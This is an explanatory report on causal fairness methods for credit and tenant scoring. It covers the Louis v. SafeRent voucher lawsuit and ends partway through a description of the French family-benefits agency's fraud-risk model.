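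The term Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if the attribute were a but the mediator took the value it would have had under a′. The direct and indirect effects add up to the attribute's total effect. Nabi and Shpitser look for the distribution closest to the real data in which the effect along the forbidden paths stays within chosen limits, usually zero, and predict from that distribution. To do so, they average over the variables on those paths, which discards the information those variables contain about the individual.

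Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keep that information and correct it. In a linear model, their fair prediction is the ordinary prediction minus the attribute's effect along the unfair paths. If benefit receipt lowers predicted repayment by one point by affecting where people live, a lender that regards that path as unfair adds one point to every recipient's score.

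### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables in any such problem into a few groups, which they call the standard fairness model: the protected attribute X, confounders Z that X does not affect, mediators W that it may affect, and the outcome Y. The analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows within each group. Their definitions, as they appear in *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024), compare a disadvantaged group x₀ with another group x₁. If x₀ stands for benefit recipients, x₁ for wage earners and Y for repaying a loan, then

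- Direct effect: DE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(Y(x₀) | x₀)
- Indirect effect: IE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) | x₀)
- Spurious effect: SE = P(Y(x₁) | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) | x₁)

The direct effect is how much more often recipients would repay if they were wage earners but kept their present mediators. The indirect effect compares that situation with one in which the mediators change too. The spurious effect compares recipients with wage earners in a world where both live on wages, so any difference must come from the confounders. The whole gap is

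P(Y | x₁) − P(Y | x₀) = DE − IE − SE

with minus signs because the last two comparisons run in the opposite direction.

Earlier work on path-specific fairness set the effect along forbidden paths to zero but did not constrain permitted ones, so a lender could exaggerate a permitted effect without breaking the rule. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) closes this gap by requiring a permitted path's effect on the score to equal its effect on the real outcome. If lower income reduces repayment by 4 points, it should also reduce the score by 4 points.

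### Income as a mediator of race

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) follows the usual pattern of treating race as the protected attribute and finances, including income and debt relative to income, as mediators. It analyses 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022, among which the racial gap in refusals was 7.9 percentage points. Rajamanickam attributes about 77 percent of the gap, or about 6 points, to the financial mediators and calls the other 23 percent a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

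That lower bound is doubtful. Rajamanickam allows for unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But the proof treats applicants who happen to have certain finances as if someone had assigned those finances to them, which is valid only if no such factor exists. Some of the remaining 1.8 points could come from wealth that the data do not record.

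In this analysis, income is a legitimate consideration for the lender, and the larger part of the gap should be remedied by other means, such as community investment. But whether income is legitimate depends on the decision. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) describes a hypothetical court that uses low household income to corroborate other evidence of guilt. Few people would accept this use of income, although the causal chain is the same, from minority status to income to decision.

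### When benefit receipt is the protected attribute

In a hypothetical example, 80 percent of a lender's past borrowers who earned wages repaid their loans, compared with 74 percent of those who received benefits. Recipients' smaller incomes account for 4 points of the 6-point gap. Another point arises because their income was due to end sooner, and the remaining point because they lived in areas where more people default.

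Suppose the lender's file contains a yes/no field for benefits and a postcode, but not the amount or end date of the income. Amount and duration then can't be modelled as mediators, so their effects are counted in the direct effect of benefit receipt. The direct effect is 5 points, the indirect effect through area is −1 point, and there is no spurious effect.

*SPARC* (2024), a method for path-specific fairness, follows the common prescription to permit legitimate indirect effects and exclude unfair direct ones. Here, that would permit the unfair effect and exclude the legitimate one. The lender would keep the penalty for a person's address and erase the 5 points that reflect how much money she has and for how long. It would expect 79 percent of recipients to repay when only 74 percent do. For every 1,000 recipients, that means 50 more defaults than planned, including some by people who took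 on a loan they could not afford.

A better approach is to split the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser give a similar medical example. Smoking exposes a person to both smoke and nicotine, but a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so it makes sense to ask about their effects separately. Benefit receipt can similarly be split into the amount of the income, its expected duration and its source. The lender may use the amount and duration but not the source. The equivalent of the nicotine patch is an employer who pays the applicant the same sum every month until the same date. If her score would be higher with that employer, the lender is penalising the source. In the invented case, the source has no effect of its own on repayment, because amount, duration and area account for all 6 points.

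Real records will rarely add up so neatly. Suppose recipients repaid 2 points less often than wage earners with the same amount, duration and area. The lender may argue that those 2 points are not about the source either, because recipients may have smaller savings, since a means-tested benefit goes only to people with little money, and savings are a fair thing to consider. Each component the lender adds leaves less in the category of source, until the protection covers hardly anything. Splitting therefore needs a closed list of components, which a legislature or regulator has to write. Regulation B comes close to having one, although its allowance for garnishment makes the boundary less clear.

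Another problem is that benefit receipt and income affect each other, whereas race affects income but is hardly affected by it. Low income qualifies a person for a benefit, which then raises her income. A causal diagram without loops therefore needs one node for income before the claim and another for current income. The earlier income is a confounder and the current income is a mediator, so part of the 4 points may be a spurious effect. Splitting income in this way helps because the lender needs only the current amount and does not have to settle how the applicant came to have it.

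The lender may also have too few people to compare. To isolate the effect of income source, it needs to compare benefit recipients with wage earners whose income is similar in amount and duration. A disability benefit can be very low and certain to continue for twenty years, but hardly anyone earns a wage like that. Any estimate for such applicants therefore depends more on the assumed form of the model than on the records. The lender can still leave source out, but it cannot reliably measure how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

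### What a threshold adds

A lender usually has to turn a score into a yes or no. Suppose it scores applicants by their probability of repaying and approves everyone at 75 percent or above. Scores are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 80 for wage earners, a mean of 74 for benefit recipients, and a standard deviation of 5 points in each. The lender then approves about 84 percent of wage earners and 42 percent of recipients, so a 6-point gap in average repayment probability produces a 42-point gap in approval rates.

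| Score the lender uses | Average for recipients | Recipients approved | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 74% | 42% | 42 points |
| Area path removed | 75% | 50% | 34 points |
| Gap exaggerated to 12 points | 68% | 8% | 76 points |

*Mind the Gap* gives a more extreme example, in which a company trains a model on past hiring where 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men got the job. The model's only input is the applicant's gender, so it scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires every man and no women.

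Plečko and Bareinboim measure the part that comes from the threshold with a quantity they call the **margin complement**. For a person with score S and a threshold t, it is

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

where the first term is 1 if the person passes and 0 if she does not. In the lending case, M averages about +4 points for wage earners (84 minus 80) and −32 for recipients (42 minus 74). The difference is 36 points, and with the 6 points already present in repayment it makes up the 42-point gap. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this division also works separately for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. When they applied it to reoffending scores from Broward County, Florida, with a threshold of 50 percent, the threshold made a marked contribution to the racial gap along all three.

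A threshold can also shrink a gap. If the invented lender approved everyone above 60 percent, it would accept nearly all applicants from both groups, and the gap would fall to about a quarter of a point.

This leads to their two versions of business necessity. CE stands for the direct, indirect or spurious effect, S for the score, Y for the real outcome and M for the margin complement.

- If a path does **not fall under business necessity**, then CE(S) = 0 and CE(M) = 0.
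- Under **weak business necessity**, CE(S) = CE(Y) and CE(M) = 0.
- Under **strong business necessity**, CE(S) = CE(Y) and CE(M) is unconstrained.

Both versions allow the score to reflect the real difference in repayment along a permitted path, but only the strong version allows the threshold to enlarge that difference. The lender with the exaggerated 12-point gap fails both, because its score shows a difference twice as large as the real one.

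The definitions treat each kind of effect as a whole. Once the attribute is split, amount, duration and area are all mediators, so a rule about "the indirect effect" cannot permit the first two and forbid the third. *PopResume* (2026), a study of software that screens job applications, avoids this problem by dividing the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies and measuring an effect for each group. When the lender uses a score threshold, the size of each effect depends on which group the analyst changes first. If recipients differed from wage earners only in area, their approval rate would be 5 percentage points lower, but once amount and duration have lowered their scores, area lowers the rate by another 8 points. *PopResume* averages over the two orders, which here gives area about 7 of the 42 points.

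Suppose a regulator permits amount and duration and forbids area. Under strong necessity, the lender can remove the area path and approve 50 percent of recipients. Under weak necessity, the gap in approvals may be no larger than the 5 points of real difference, so the lender has to approve about 79 percent of recipients and would need to lower their threshold to about 71 on the adjusted score. It would then accept recipients with a 70 percent chance of repaying while refusing wage earners with a 74 percent chance.

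That is a lot to ask of a lender whose threshold is its break-even point, and strong necessity seems the fairer standard there. Weak necessity is more persuasive where the threshold is chosen for convenience. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a hospital that more closely monitors the half of its intensive-care patients at highest risk, a cutoff that marks no medical change. A lender could also avoid much of the problem by varying loan size gradually with the score.

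The law is also an obstacle. A lender can lower the threshold for recipients, or add a point to their scores as Chiappa and Gillam's method does, only by using benefit receipt as an input, which Regulation B generally forbids. Di Bello and colleagues accept the explicit use of a protected trait where it equalises people's risk of a wrong decision, but the regulation contains no general exception for this.

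### Policies that leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues showed in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that causal rules can harm the people they are meant to protect. They simulated 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities on average and therefore lower test scores. The college wanted both more graduates and more diversity, and knew only each applicant's race and score. A path-specific rule forbade race from affecting admission through opportunities and test scores. The best policy that satisfied the rule was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Other policies with the same number of places produced more graduates and more diversity.

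The rule leads to a lottery because it requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different along the forbidden path. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if all of those people have the same chance she does. If she might have had any test score, those people include everyone in the other group, so everyone in that group has the highest chance. The same argument, applied to a member of that group, shows that everyone in the first applicant's group has it too.

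They also proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is **strongly Pareto dominated**, meaning that there is another affordable policy that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer. The decision-makers in this class rank applicants within each group in the same way and differ only in how much they value diversity.

This result does not apply to the invented lender, because of an exception that Nilforoshan and colleagues point out. If the forbidden path shifts everyone's score by the same constant, a policy with thresholds that differ by that constant is fair. Area lowers every recipient's score by exactly 1 point, so the lender can approve wage earners at 75 and recipients at 74. A lender that placed extra value on lending to recipients, equal to one point of repayment probability, would choose the same policy, so no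 alternative is better for everyone. They expect constant shifts to be rare, and for postcodes they are surely right, since some recipients live in expensive areas.

Even without a constant shift, the lottery need not arise in credit. It arises in the admissions example because the only useful fact about an applicant, her test score, lies on the forbidden path. Their theorem allows decisions to depend on facts that the path does not affect, so a lender that forbids only the path through area can still use amount and duration. It must then ignore area and source, which is the purpose of the rule. The broader result still applies, in that a lender that also used area, and offset this with a lower threshold for recipients, could probably collect more repayments and lend to more recipients. But the loss from ignoring area should be small when area explains only 1 point in 6, and the alternative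 faces the same legal obstacle as before.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes a way to measure such losses path by path, and reports that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict on real datasets. The invented case shows why it helps to measure each path separately. Ignoring area makes the average prediction for recipients wrong by 1 point, and ignoring amount and duration makes it wrong by 5. If the lender squares these errors, as statisticians often do, the second is 25 times as large as the first.

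Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and have the decision-maker state how much it values each outcome, including diversity, then pick the policy with the best expected results. Causal reasoning would still matter for predicting those results. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) treats the disagreement as a moral one and considers both sides defensible. Someone who values a fairness constraint as a means to good outcomes has reason to give it up if the resulting policy makes everyone worse off, while someone who values it as an end in itself may accept that loss. Regulation B's ban on discounting benefit income seems more like an end in itself, since it holds even where benefit receipt predicts default.

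### Disputed diagrams

All of this depends on having the right causal diagram, and data alone are often not enough to determine it. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that two different diagrams can produce exactly the same data, with unresolved discrimination in one and none in the other. No statistic calculated from the attribute, the features, the outcomes and the predictions can distinguish them.

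*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods of inferring a causal diagram from data to the same census records, which researchers often use to predict who has a high income. A path that mattered for fairness could appear under one method and be absent or unresolved under another. The paper proposes "Causal Cards", on which an organisation records its diagram, its assumptions, what it left out and whether its conclusion holds under other plausible diagrams. It also proposes that "we cannot tell" should count as a legitimate finding. This is sensible, though a completed card does not settle how a lender should treat the next applicant.

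The standard fairness model reduces the problem, because the analyst only has to sort variables into groups. *FairPFN* (2025) notes that it requires less causal knowledge than counterfactual fairness does. But the sorting can be contentious when benefit receipt is the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode as an example of a confounder, which the attribute does not affect. Area is a confounder if a person claims a benefit because there are no jobs where she lives, but it is a mediator if she lives there because it is all she can afford on the benefit. The same 1 point is spurious in the first case and indirect in the second. A regulator that wants to exclude it should therefore name area rather than rely on a ban on indirect effects.

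When researchers cannot determine the effect exactly, some calculate a range of possible values, an approach called partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to these measures. Thresholds make such ranges wide. If the lender knows only that area accounts for between 0 and 3 points, removing the area path could leave the approval rate for recipients anywhere from 42 to 66 percent.

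*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of permitted paths to text generated by language models. When the data are not enough to calculate the effect along a permitted path, the paper assumes that people keep their rank when their circumstances change. In the lending case, a benefit recipient with a higher income than 30 percent of recipients would, as a wage earner, have a higher income than 30 percent of wage earners. This assumption gives a definite answer, but someone whose disability keeps her out of work might well not keep her income rank if she had a job.

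### Who chooses the permitted paths

Better data would not settle which paths are fair. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be a fair reason to hire fewer women for construction work but not for accounting. Plečko and Bareinboim leave the choice to social consensus and legal requirements. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as allowing institutions to decide which paths are admissible. This is worrying if the institution is the lender, because it would have a strong incentive to classify whatever improves its predictions as a business necessity.

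*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone making a counterfactual comparison must first decide which imaginary worlds to consider and how close they are to the real one. For a benefit recipient, "if she had lived on wages" could mean that she received the same income from an employer, earned the wage she could actually get, or earned the typical wage in her town. The first comparison isolates the source of her income, while the other two also include everything else that would change if she found work.

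The method at least makes the choice of permitted influences explicit, which partly answers the objection. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) state the permitted exceptions as a formal rule and use software to prove that a program treats people differently only within those exceptions. In their loan example, applicants near retirement need a credit score of 8 where others need 6, because they have less time to repay. Auditors can then debate whether that exception is justified without first having to discover it. A similar rule for benefits could list only their amount and duration.

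*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) objects to tracing paths from a protected attribute because this misses injustice that comes from people's surroundings. For example, suppose a benefit recipient and a low-paid cleaner live in the same block of flats, and the lender takes a point off each of their scores for the address. If the lender corrects only the path that begins with benefit receipt, the recipient gets her point back and the cleaner does not. Kilbertus and colleagues' proxy rule handles this better, because a lender that follows it cancels the effect of area for every applicant and doesn't need to know who receives a benefit.

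## Housing vouchers and the SafeRent tenant score

The credit rules in the last two sections are mostly meant to stop lenders from holding benefit receipt against an applicant. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a Massachusetts lawsuit, tenants complained instead that a scoring company had left out their housing vouchers, a benefit that pays most of the rent directly to the landlord. The company therefore scored them as if they had to pay the whole rent themselves.

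### The two applicants

In 2021 Mary Louis applied for a flat in Malden, near Boston. She had a voucher that covered about 69 percent of her rent. The management company, Metropolitan Management Group, rejected her because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in a worse flat that cost $200 a month more, according to the amended complaint published by the National Consumer Law Center (2022), one of the groups that represented her.

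Monica Douglas, whose voucher pays about 57 percent of her rent, applied to a different company. It rejected her because of her credit history and an eviction. She said her landlord had evicted her because the landlord wanted the flat for a relative. After a local housing group took up her case, the company reversed its decision.

The two women sued SafeRent in May 2022, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. The third plaintiff was the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a non-profit that helps voucher holders find homes. Its staff often met clients who had been excellent tenants but had other debts, usually on store cards. These clients risk losing their vouchers if many applications fail, because a new voucher lapses after 120 days unless the housing authority extends it.

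### What went into the score

SafeRent gave each applicant a score between 200 and 800. It disclosed that it used credit bureau data, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions, but not how it weighted them. The score included debts unrelated to renting, and the credit records did not contain income or savings. The plaintiffs alleged that the score also did not account for housing vouchers.

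Each landlord chose the cut-off scores but could not change the formula. For example, a landlord might accept everyone at 500 or above, ask for a larger deposit from people between 450 and 499, and refuse the rest. One property manager described sending off an applicant's details and waiting for a passing score, and wrote of those who failed, "We do not know why they were denied".

### Why leaving out the voucher made the score less accurate

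In 2021 Massachusetts housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher, while tenants spent an average of $423 on rent and utilities. The plaintiffs' claim that a voucher covers over 73 percent of the rent on average comes from these figures. A tenant's share is usually 30 percent of her income after certain deductions. If she loses her job, her share falls and the voucher covers more.

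Suppose three people apply for a flat that rents for $1,600 a month. The first has an old store-card debt of $900 and a voucher that covers $1,170 of the rent, leaving her $430 to pay. The second has the same debt but no voucher. The third has neither. The landlord's cut-off is a tenant score of 500. Suppose also that tenants who score 480 miss their payment one month in ten, and tenants who score 520 miss it one month in twenty.

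| Applicant | Owes each month | Score | Average loss per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher, card debt | $430 | 480 | $43 | Refused |
| No voucher, card debt | $1,600 | 480 | $160 | Refused |
| No voucher, no debt | $1,600 | 520 | $80 | Accepted |

The landlord refuses the voucher holder, even though she would cost it the least. She would cost as much as the person it accepts only if she missed her share of the rent almost one month in five.

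Training a model on landlords' actual losses would not solve this unless the model had the voucher as an input. Suppose 100 applicants have the same card debt, and 20 of them have a voucher like hers. Landlords lose an average of about $137 a month across the whole group, so the model predicts $137 for everyone. That is $94 too much for the voucher holders and $23 too little for the others. The model is unfair to voucher holders even without using a proxy, because it lacks the fact that distinguishes them from other people with the same debt.

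How much it matters that the score omits vouchers depends on what the score is supposed to predict. A voucher clearly reduces the amount of rent a landlord could lose. It may do less to reduce the chance that a tenant ever pays late, since she can miss a payment of $430 as well as one of $1,600. It should still help that her share of the rent falls if her income does. The case ended before any court examined data on how voucher holders with low scores pay their rent.

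A voucher is direct evidence of how much of the rent is secure, so counting it would not have given people on benefits special treatment.

### The claims and SafeRent's defence

The plaintiffs argued separately that SafeRent's score had unequal effects by race and by source of income. They did not accuse the company of intending to discriminate.

The race claim relied on the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, so a score based largely on credit history would probably exclude more Black and Hispanic applicants. The federal Act does not cover vouchers, so the source-of-income claim relied only on Massachusetts law, which forbids landlords to discriminate against people who receive rental assistance. The formula treated voucher holders like anyone else with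 the same credit file, but voucher holders have low incomes, and people with low incomes tend to have lower credit scores. The plaintiffs also argued that the usual business reason for checking credit is much weaker when a public agency pays most of the rent.

SafeRent Solutions (2022) asked the court to dismiss the case. It mainly argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide whom to accept. They set the cut-offs and can make exceptions, as Douglas's landlord did. It also argued that checking credit is reasonable because voucher holders still owe part of the rent, and cited a federal handbook that allows owners of subsidised buildings to reject applicants with poor credit.

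SafeRent's strongest argument was that the plaintiffs had figures for the general population and for people on low incomes, but none that compared voucher holders with other applicants. Housing authorities may turn down people with bad credit when they give out vouchers, so voucher holders could have better credit than other poor people. SafeRent also warned that landlords would have to start recording applicants' race to avoid such claims. That warning doesn't apply to the voucher claim, since a landlord has to know about a voucher to be paid.

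In July 2023, District Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* let both discrimination claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume the facts in the complaint were true. She noted that the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable because of race, without limiting this to landlords. SafeRent could therefore be liable if it alone controlled the formula and sent landlords an "accept" or "decline". The federal government had supported this reading, according to the Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. Under Massachusetts law, it was enough for SafeRent to have helped a landlord discriminate.

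Kelley accepted the general figures for the time being. She reasoned that if low credit scores lead to refusals, and voucher holders tend to have low credit scores, more of them will be refused. She thought the risk greater where a score does not account for what the voucher pays. She also declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not knowing the weights, which SafeRent kept secret. She dismissed a separate consumer protection claim because they had not alleged sufficiently egregious conduct.

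Six days earlier, a judge in Connecticut had ruled for the same company, then called CoreLogic, on Fair Housing Act claims about a different screening service (*Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, Bryant, 2023). After a trial, the judge found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the company made housing unavailable. SafeRent's main defence might therefore have succeeded in Massachusetts too, if the evidence had shown that landlords often overrode its scores.

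### The settlement

In March 2024 SafeRent agreed to settle the case before trial for up to $2.275 million, under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024). Up to $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the court awarded all of it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The other $1.175 million was to cover administrative costs and payments of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas, with the rest going to Massachusetts voucher holders whom landlords had refused because of their scores.

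SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years, ending by about spring 2030. It had left vouchers out of its formula, but landlords who want a score from its ordinary models must now certify that the applicant has no voucher. Otherwise, they receive the underlying records without a score or a recommendation. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by another of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes this as protection for voucher holders in Massachusetts, but the clause is not limited to any state.

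There are two exceptions. SafeRent may score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), or another organisation that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them. It may also pass on an ordinary credit score, such as a FICO score. The second exception is a serious weakness because a FICO score predicts loan repayment and does not account for vouchers, so a landlord could replace the SafeRent Score with something even less suited to screening tenants. A landlord who reads the records can instead weigh the voucher and the references, which Metropolitan would not do for Louis.

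The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts gave the settlement final approval on 20 November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from treating the settlement as evidence of it. The court found the terms fair to the tenants but did not decide whether the score predicted rent payments badly, whether voucher holders failed it more often, or whether landlords had a good enough reason to use it. The settlement does not bind other screening companies, and Metropolitan did not sign it. Kelley's 2023 ruling remains useful to future plaintiffs, but it established only that such a claim can go forward.

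### What landlords worry about, and what the score measured

A landlord may have practical reasons to avoid vouchers. The housing authority must inspect the flat and approve the rent before it starts paying, and the flat may stand empty in the meantime. Inspections continue during the tenancy, and the authority can withhold payments if the landlord fails to make repairs. The tenant may not pay her share of the rent. She may also damage the flat, and the voucher does not cover repairs.

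The score cannot have measured the burden of inspections and paperwork, because every voucher brings these whatever the tenant's credit record, and the formula did not take vouchers into account. A landlord who objects to the paperwork is objecting to the voucher. Massachusetts law does not excuse this, because it also forbids landlords to refuse tenants over a subsidy program's requirements.

The score was more relevant to the tenant's share of the rent. A landlord has good reason to care about $423 a month, and people who have fallen behind on other bills might also fall behind on rent. The plaintiffs replied with a 2019 Federal Reserve survey. Among people who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid, 45 percent expected to put off a credit card bill and only 23 percent their rent or mortgage. This shows that people tend to pay for housing first, but not whether someone who has missed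 card payments is more likely than other people to miss rent, which is what a landlord needs to know. As a compromise, the plaintiffs suggested using debts unrelated to renting only for applicants without landlord references. That seems sensible, since Louis's 16 years of rent payments are better evidence of reliability as a tenant than a store card is.

SafeRent's marketing also promised that people with high scores "treat the property with care, and stay for longer periods". None of the inputs it disclosed measures damage, except perhaps eviction records. Credit history might still be correlated with damage, but SafeRent would have had to show this from its own data. Leaving out the voucher probably also made the score worse at predicting length of stay. The plaintiffs put the average stay of a Massachusetts voucher holder at more than 21 years. Their estimate that about 7 percent moved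 in the past year suggests an average closer to 14 years, which is still very long.

### How often landlords refuse vouchers

Many landlords turn voucher holders away before running a credit check. In a 2018 study for the federal housing department, the Urban Institute had testers contact landlords who had advertised flats within the price range for vouchers. In Fort Worth, 78 percent of landlords said they did not take vouchers, compared with 76 percent in Los Angeles, 67 percent in Philadelphia, 31 percent in Newark and 15 percent in Washington, D.C.

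Washington, Newark and Philadelphia had laws that protected voucher holders, and the other two cities did not. The laws may well help, but Philadelphia's figure suggests that a law achieves little if landlords don't expect anyone to enforce it. Five cities are also too few to separate the effect of a law from that of the local housing market. A 2001 national study for the department by Meryl Finkel and Larry Buron found that voucher holders in places with such laws were about 12 percentage points more likely to find a home. That study can't isolate the laws' effect either, because landlords in those places may already have been more willing to accept vouchers.

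States that protect voucher holders include California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. Michigan began doing so in 2025, but only for landlords with at least five units. Texas and Indiana bar their cities from requiring private landlords to accept vouchers.

### Minimum income and credit checks

A ban on refusing vouchers does little to help voucher holders if landlords can require an income that none of them has. The Maryland applicant in the first section failed a rule requiring an income of three times the rent when the landlord applied it to the full rent, but passed when he applied it to her share.

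Almost every voucher holder would pass an income test based on her own share of the rent. Anyone who pays 30 percent of her income in rent earns more than three times what she pays. She can fail only if the flat costs more than the standard rent the housing authority has set for the area, when her share may approach 40 percent of her income. The voucher program already sets the tenant's share according to her income, so a high pass rate doesn't mean the test is too lenient.

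California requires landlords to base any income standard on the tenant's share of the rent, and Washington State requires them to subtract the voucher from the rent before applying one. Since 2024, California landlords who want to check the credit history of an applicant with a rent subsidy must also let the applicant offer other evidence that she can pay her share. Louis had offered Metropolitan similar evidence.

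### The federal rule on unequal effects

Louis's race claim depended on the Fair Housing Act covering policies with unequal effects. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a test for such claims in a 2013 regulation, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows them. The first Trump administration rewrote the test in 2020, a federal court blocked the new version, and the Biden administration restored the old one in 2023, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026).

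That title is premature, because HUD (2026) only proposed to delete the test in January 2026. In an August notice, HUD (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal, and also proposed to remove liability for unequal effects from its separate rules for organisations that receive federal housing money. The department already gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination in its enforcement, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a guide from the National Apartment Association, a landlords' group.

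Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that if HUD deletes the test, courts will have to decide for themselves when a claim about unequal effects can succeed. The Supreme Court's decision would still stand, so tenants could still bring race claims like Louis's. In this respect they are better off than borrowers, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the credit statute does not cover unequal effects.

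A claim about the voucher itself depends on state law, which HUD cannot repeal. The federal changes could still affect it, because some states use the federal test. Kelley held that the state and federal discrimination claims in Louis's case would "rise or fall together", because Massachusetts courts follow the same steps as federal courts. If federal judges make those steps harder to satisfy, state judges will have to decide whether to do the same. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing (NFHA, 2026).

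## Choosing which benefit recipients to check in France

In France, campaigners object to a score that includes people's benefits, whereas the Massachusetts tenants complained that a score left theirs out. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), the national family benefits agency, pays family allowances, housing aid and income support to 13.8 million households a month through 101 local offices. Eligibility for much of this money depends on income, so the agency has to know recipients' incomes. But Cnaf also uses income and benefits to predict risk and choose which households its staff should check.

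Payments depend largely on what households declare about their earnings, family and housing, and the rules are complicated enough that mistakes are common. In 2024 the local offices carried out 31.5 million checks, according to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note. About 92 percent were automatic corrections made after another agency, such as the unemployment office, sent its data. Staff carried out the other 2.5 million or so. They did nearly all of these by examining documents, but they did 91,000 on site, often in people's homes.

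The score selected 166,000 households for a check that year. Cnaf's press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), emphasises that this is less than 1 percent of all checks. That comparison is not very informative, because the total includes automatic exchanges of data, which require nothing from the household. The score accounts for about half of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

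### What the score predicts

The model estimates the chance that a household has received at least €600 too much over a period of at least six months. It does not predict underpayments, but checks can uncover them, and a quarter of the money that checks corrected in 2024 was owed to households. Cnaf focuses on overpayments because it estimates that 60 percent of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments.

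Cnaf built the model from 12,000 files that it had picked at random and checked, covering October 2021 to March 2023. In this sample, 18 percent of households had a long and large overpayment. The random sample is a strength because an agency that trains a model on its past targeted checks mostly learns about people it already suspected. Cnaf then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact a weight, and froze the weights for several years so that the results of new checks cannot affect the model.

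This version has been in use since January 2026. It replaces a 2018 model that Cnaf built on data from 2015 to 2017. The target is the same, but €600 is now worth less, so overpayments that are somewhat smaller in real terms count. Cnaf also screened the variables before fitting the new model, keeping a sensitive one only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. This ruled out gender and address. Cnaf dropped nationality because it considered it too sensitive, even though some rules differ for foreigners. It also excluded records of logins, phone calls and earlier checks. It was willing to use disability benefits, but they did not predict overpayments well enough to be included in the final model.

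The new version has two sub-models because France has changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025, the quarterly forms for two benefits have come pre-filled with figures from employers and other agencies. One sub-model, with 17 variables, covers the months before this change, and the other, with 11, covers the months after it. The final score weights each sub-model by the number of months it covers. For a household scored in December 2026 in most of the country, three of the previous 24 months fall before the change, so the newer sub-model counts for seven-eighths of the score. From March 2027 it will count for all of it.

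### Facts that raise or lower a score

Two benefits are important here: the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), a minimum income for people with little or no other money, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people in low-paid work. Recipients of either have to declare their income every three months.

Cnaf publishes the weights as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that a household has a large overpayment divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 2 means that a fact about the household doubles the odds when the other variables stay the same.

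| Fact about the household | Odds ratio before pre-filling | Odds ratio after pre-filling | Share with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits above €1,400 a month (compared with under €200) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Wage top-up above €250 a month (compared with none) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| RSA above €560 a month (compared with none) | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
| Moved on or off RSA at least twice in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
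| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Self-employed work | not used | 1.8 | 44% |
| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards | not used | 2.9 | 48% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage (compared with none) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

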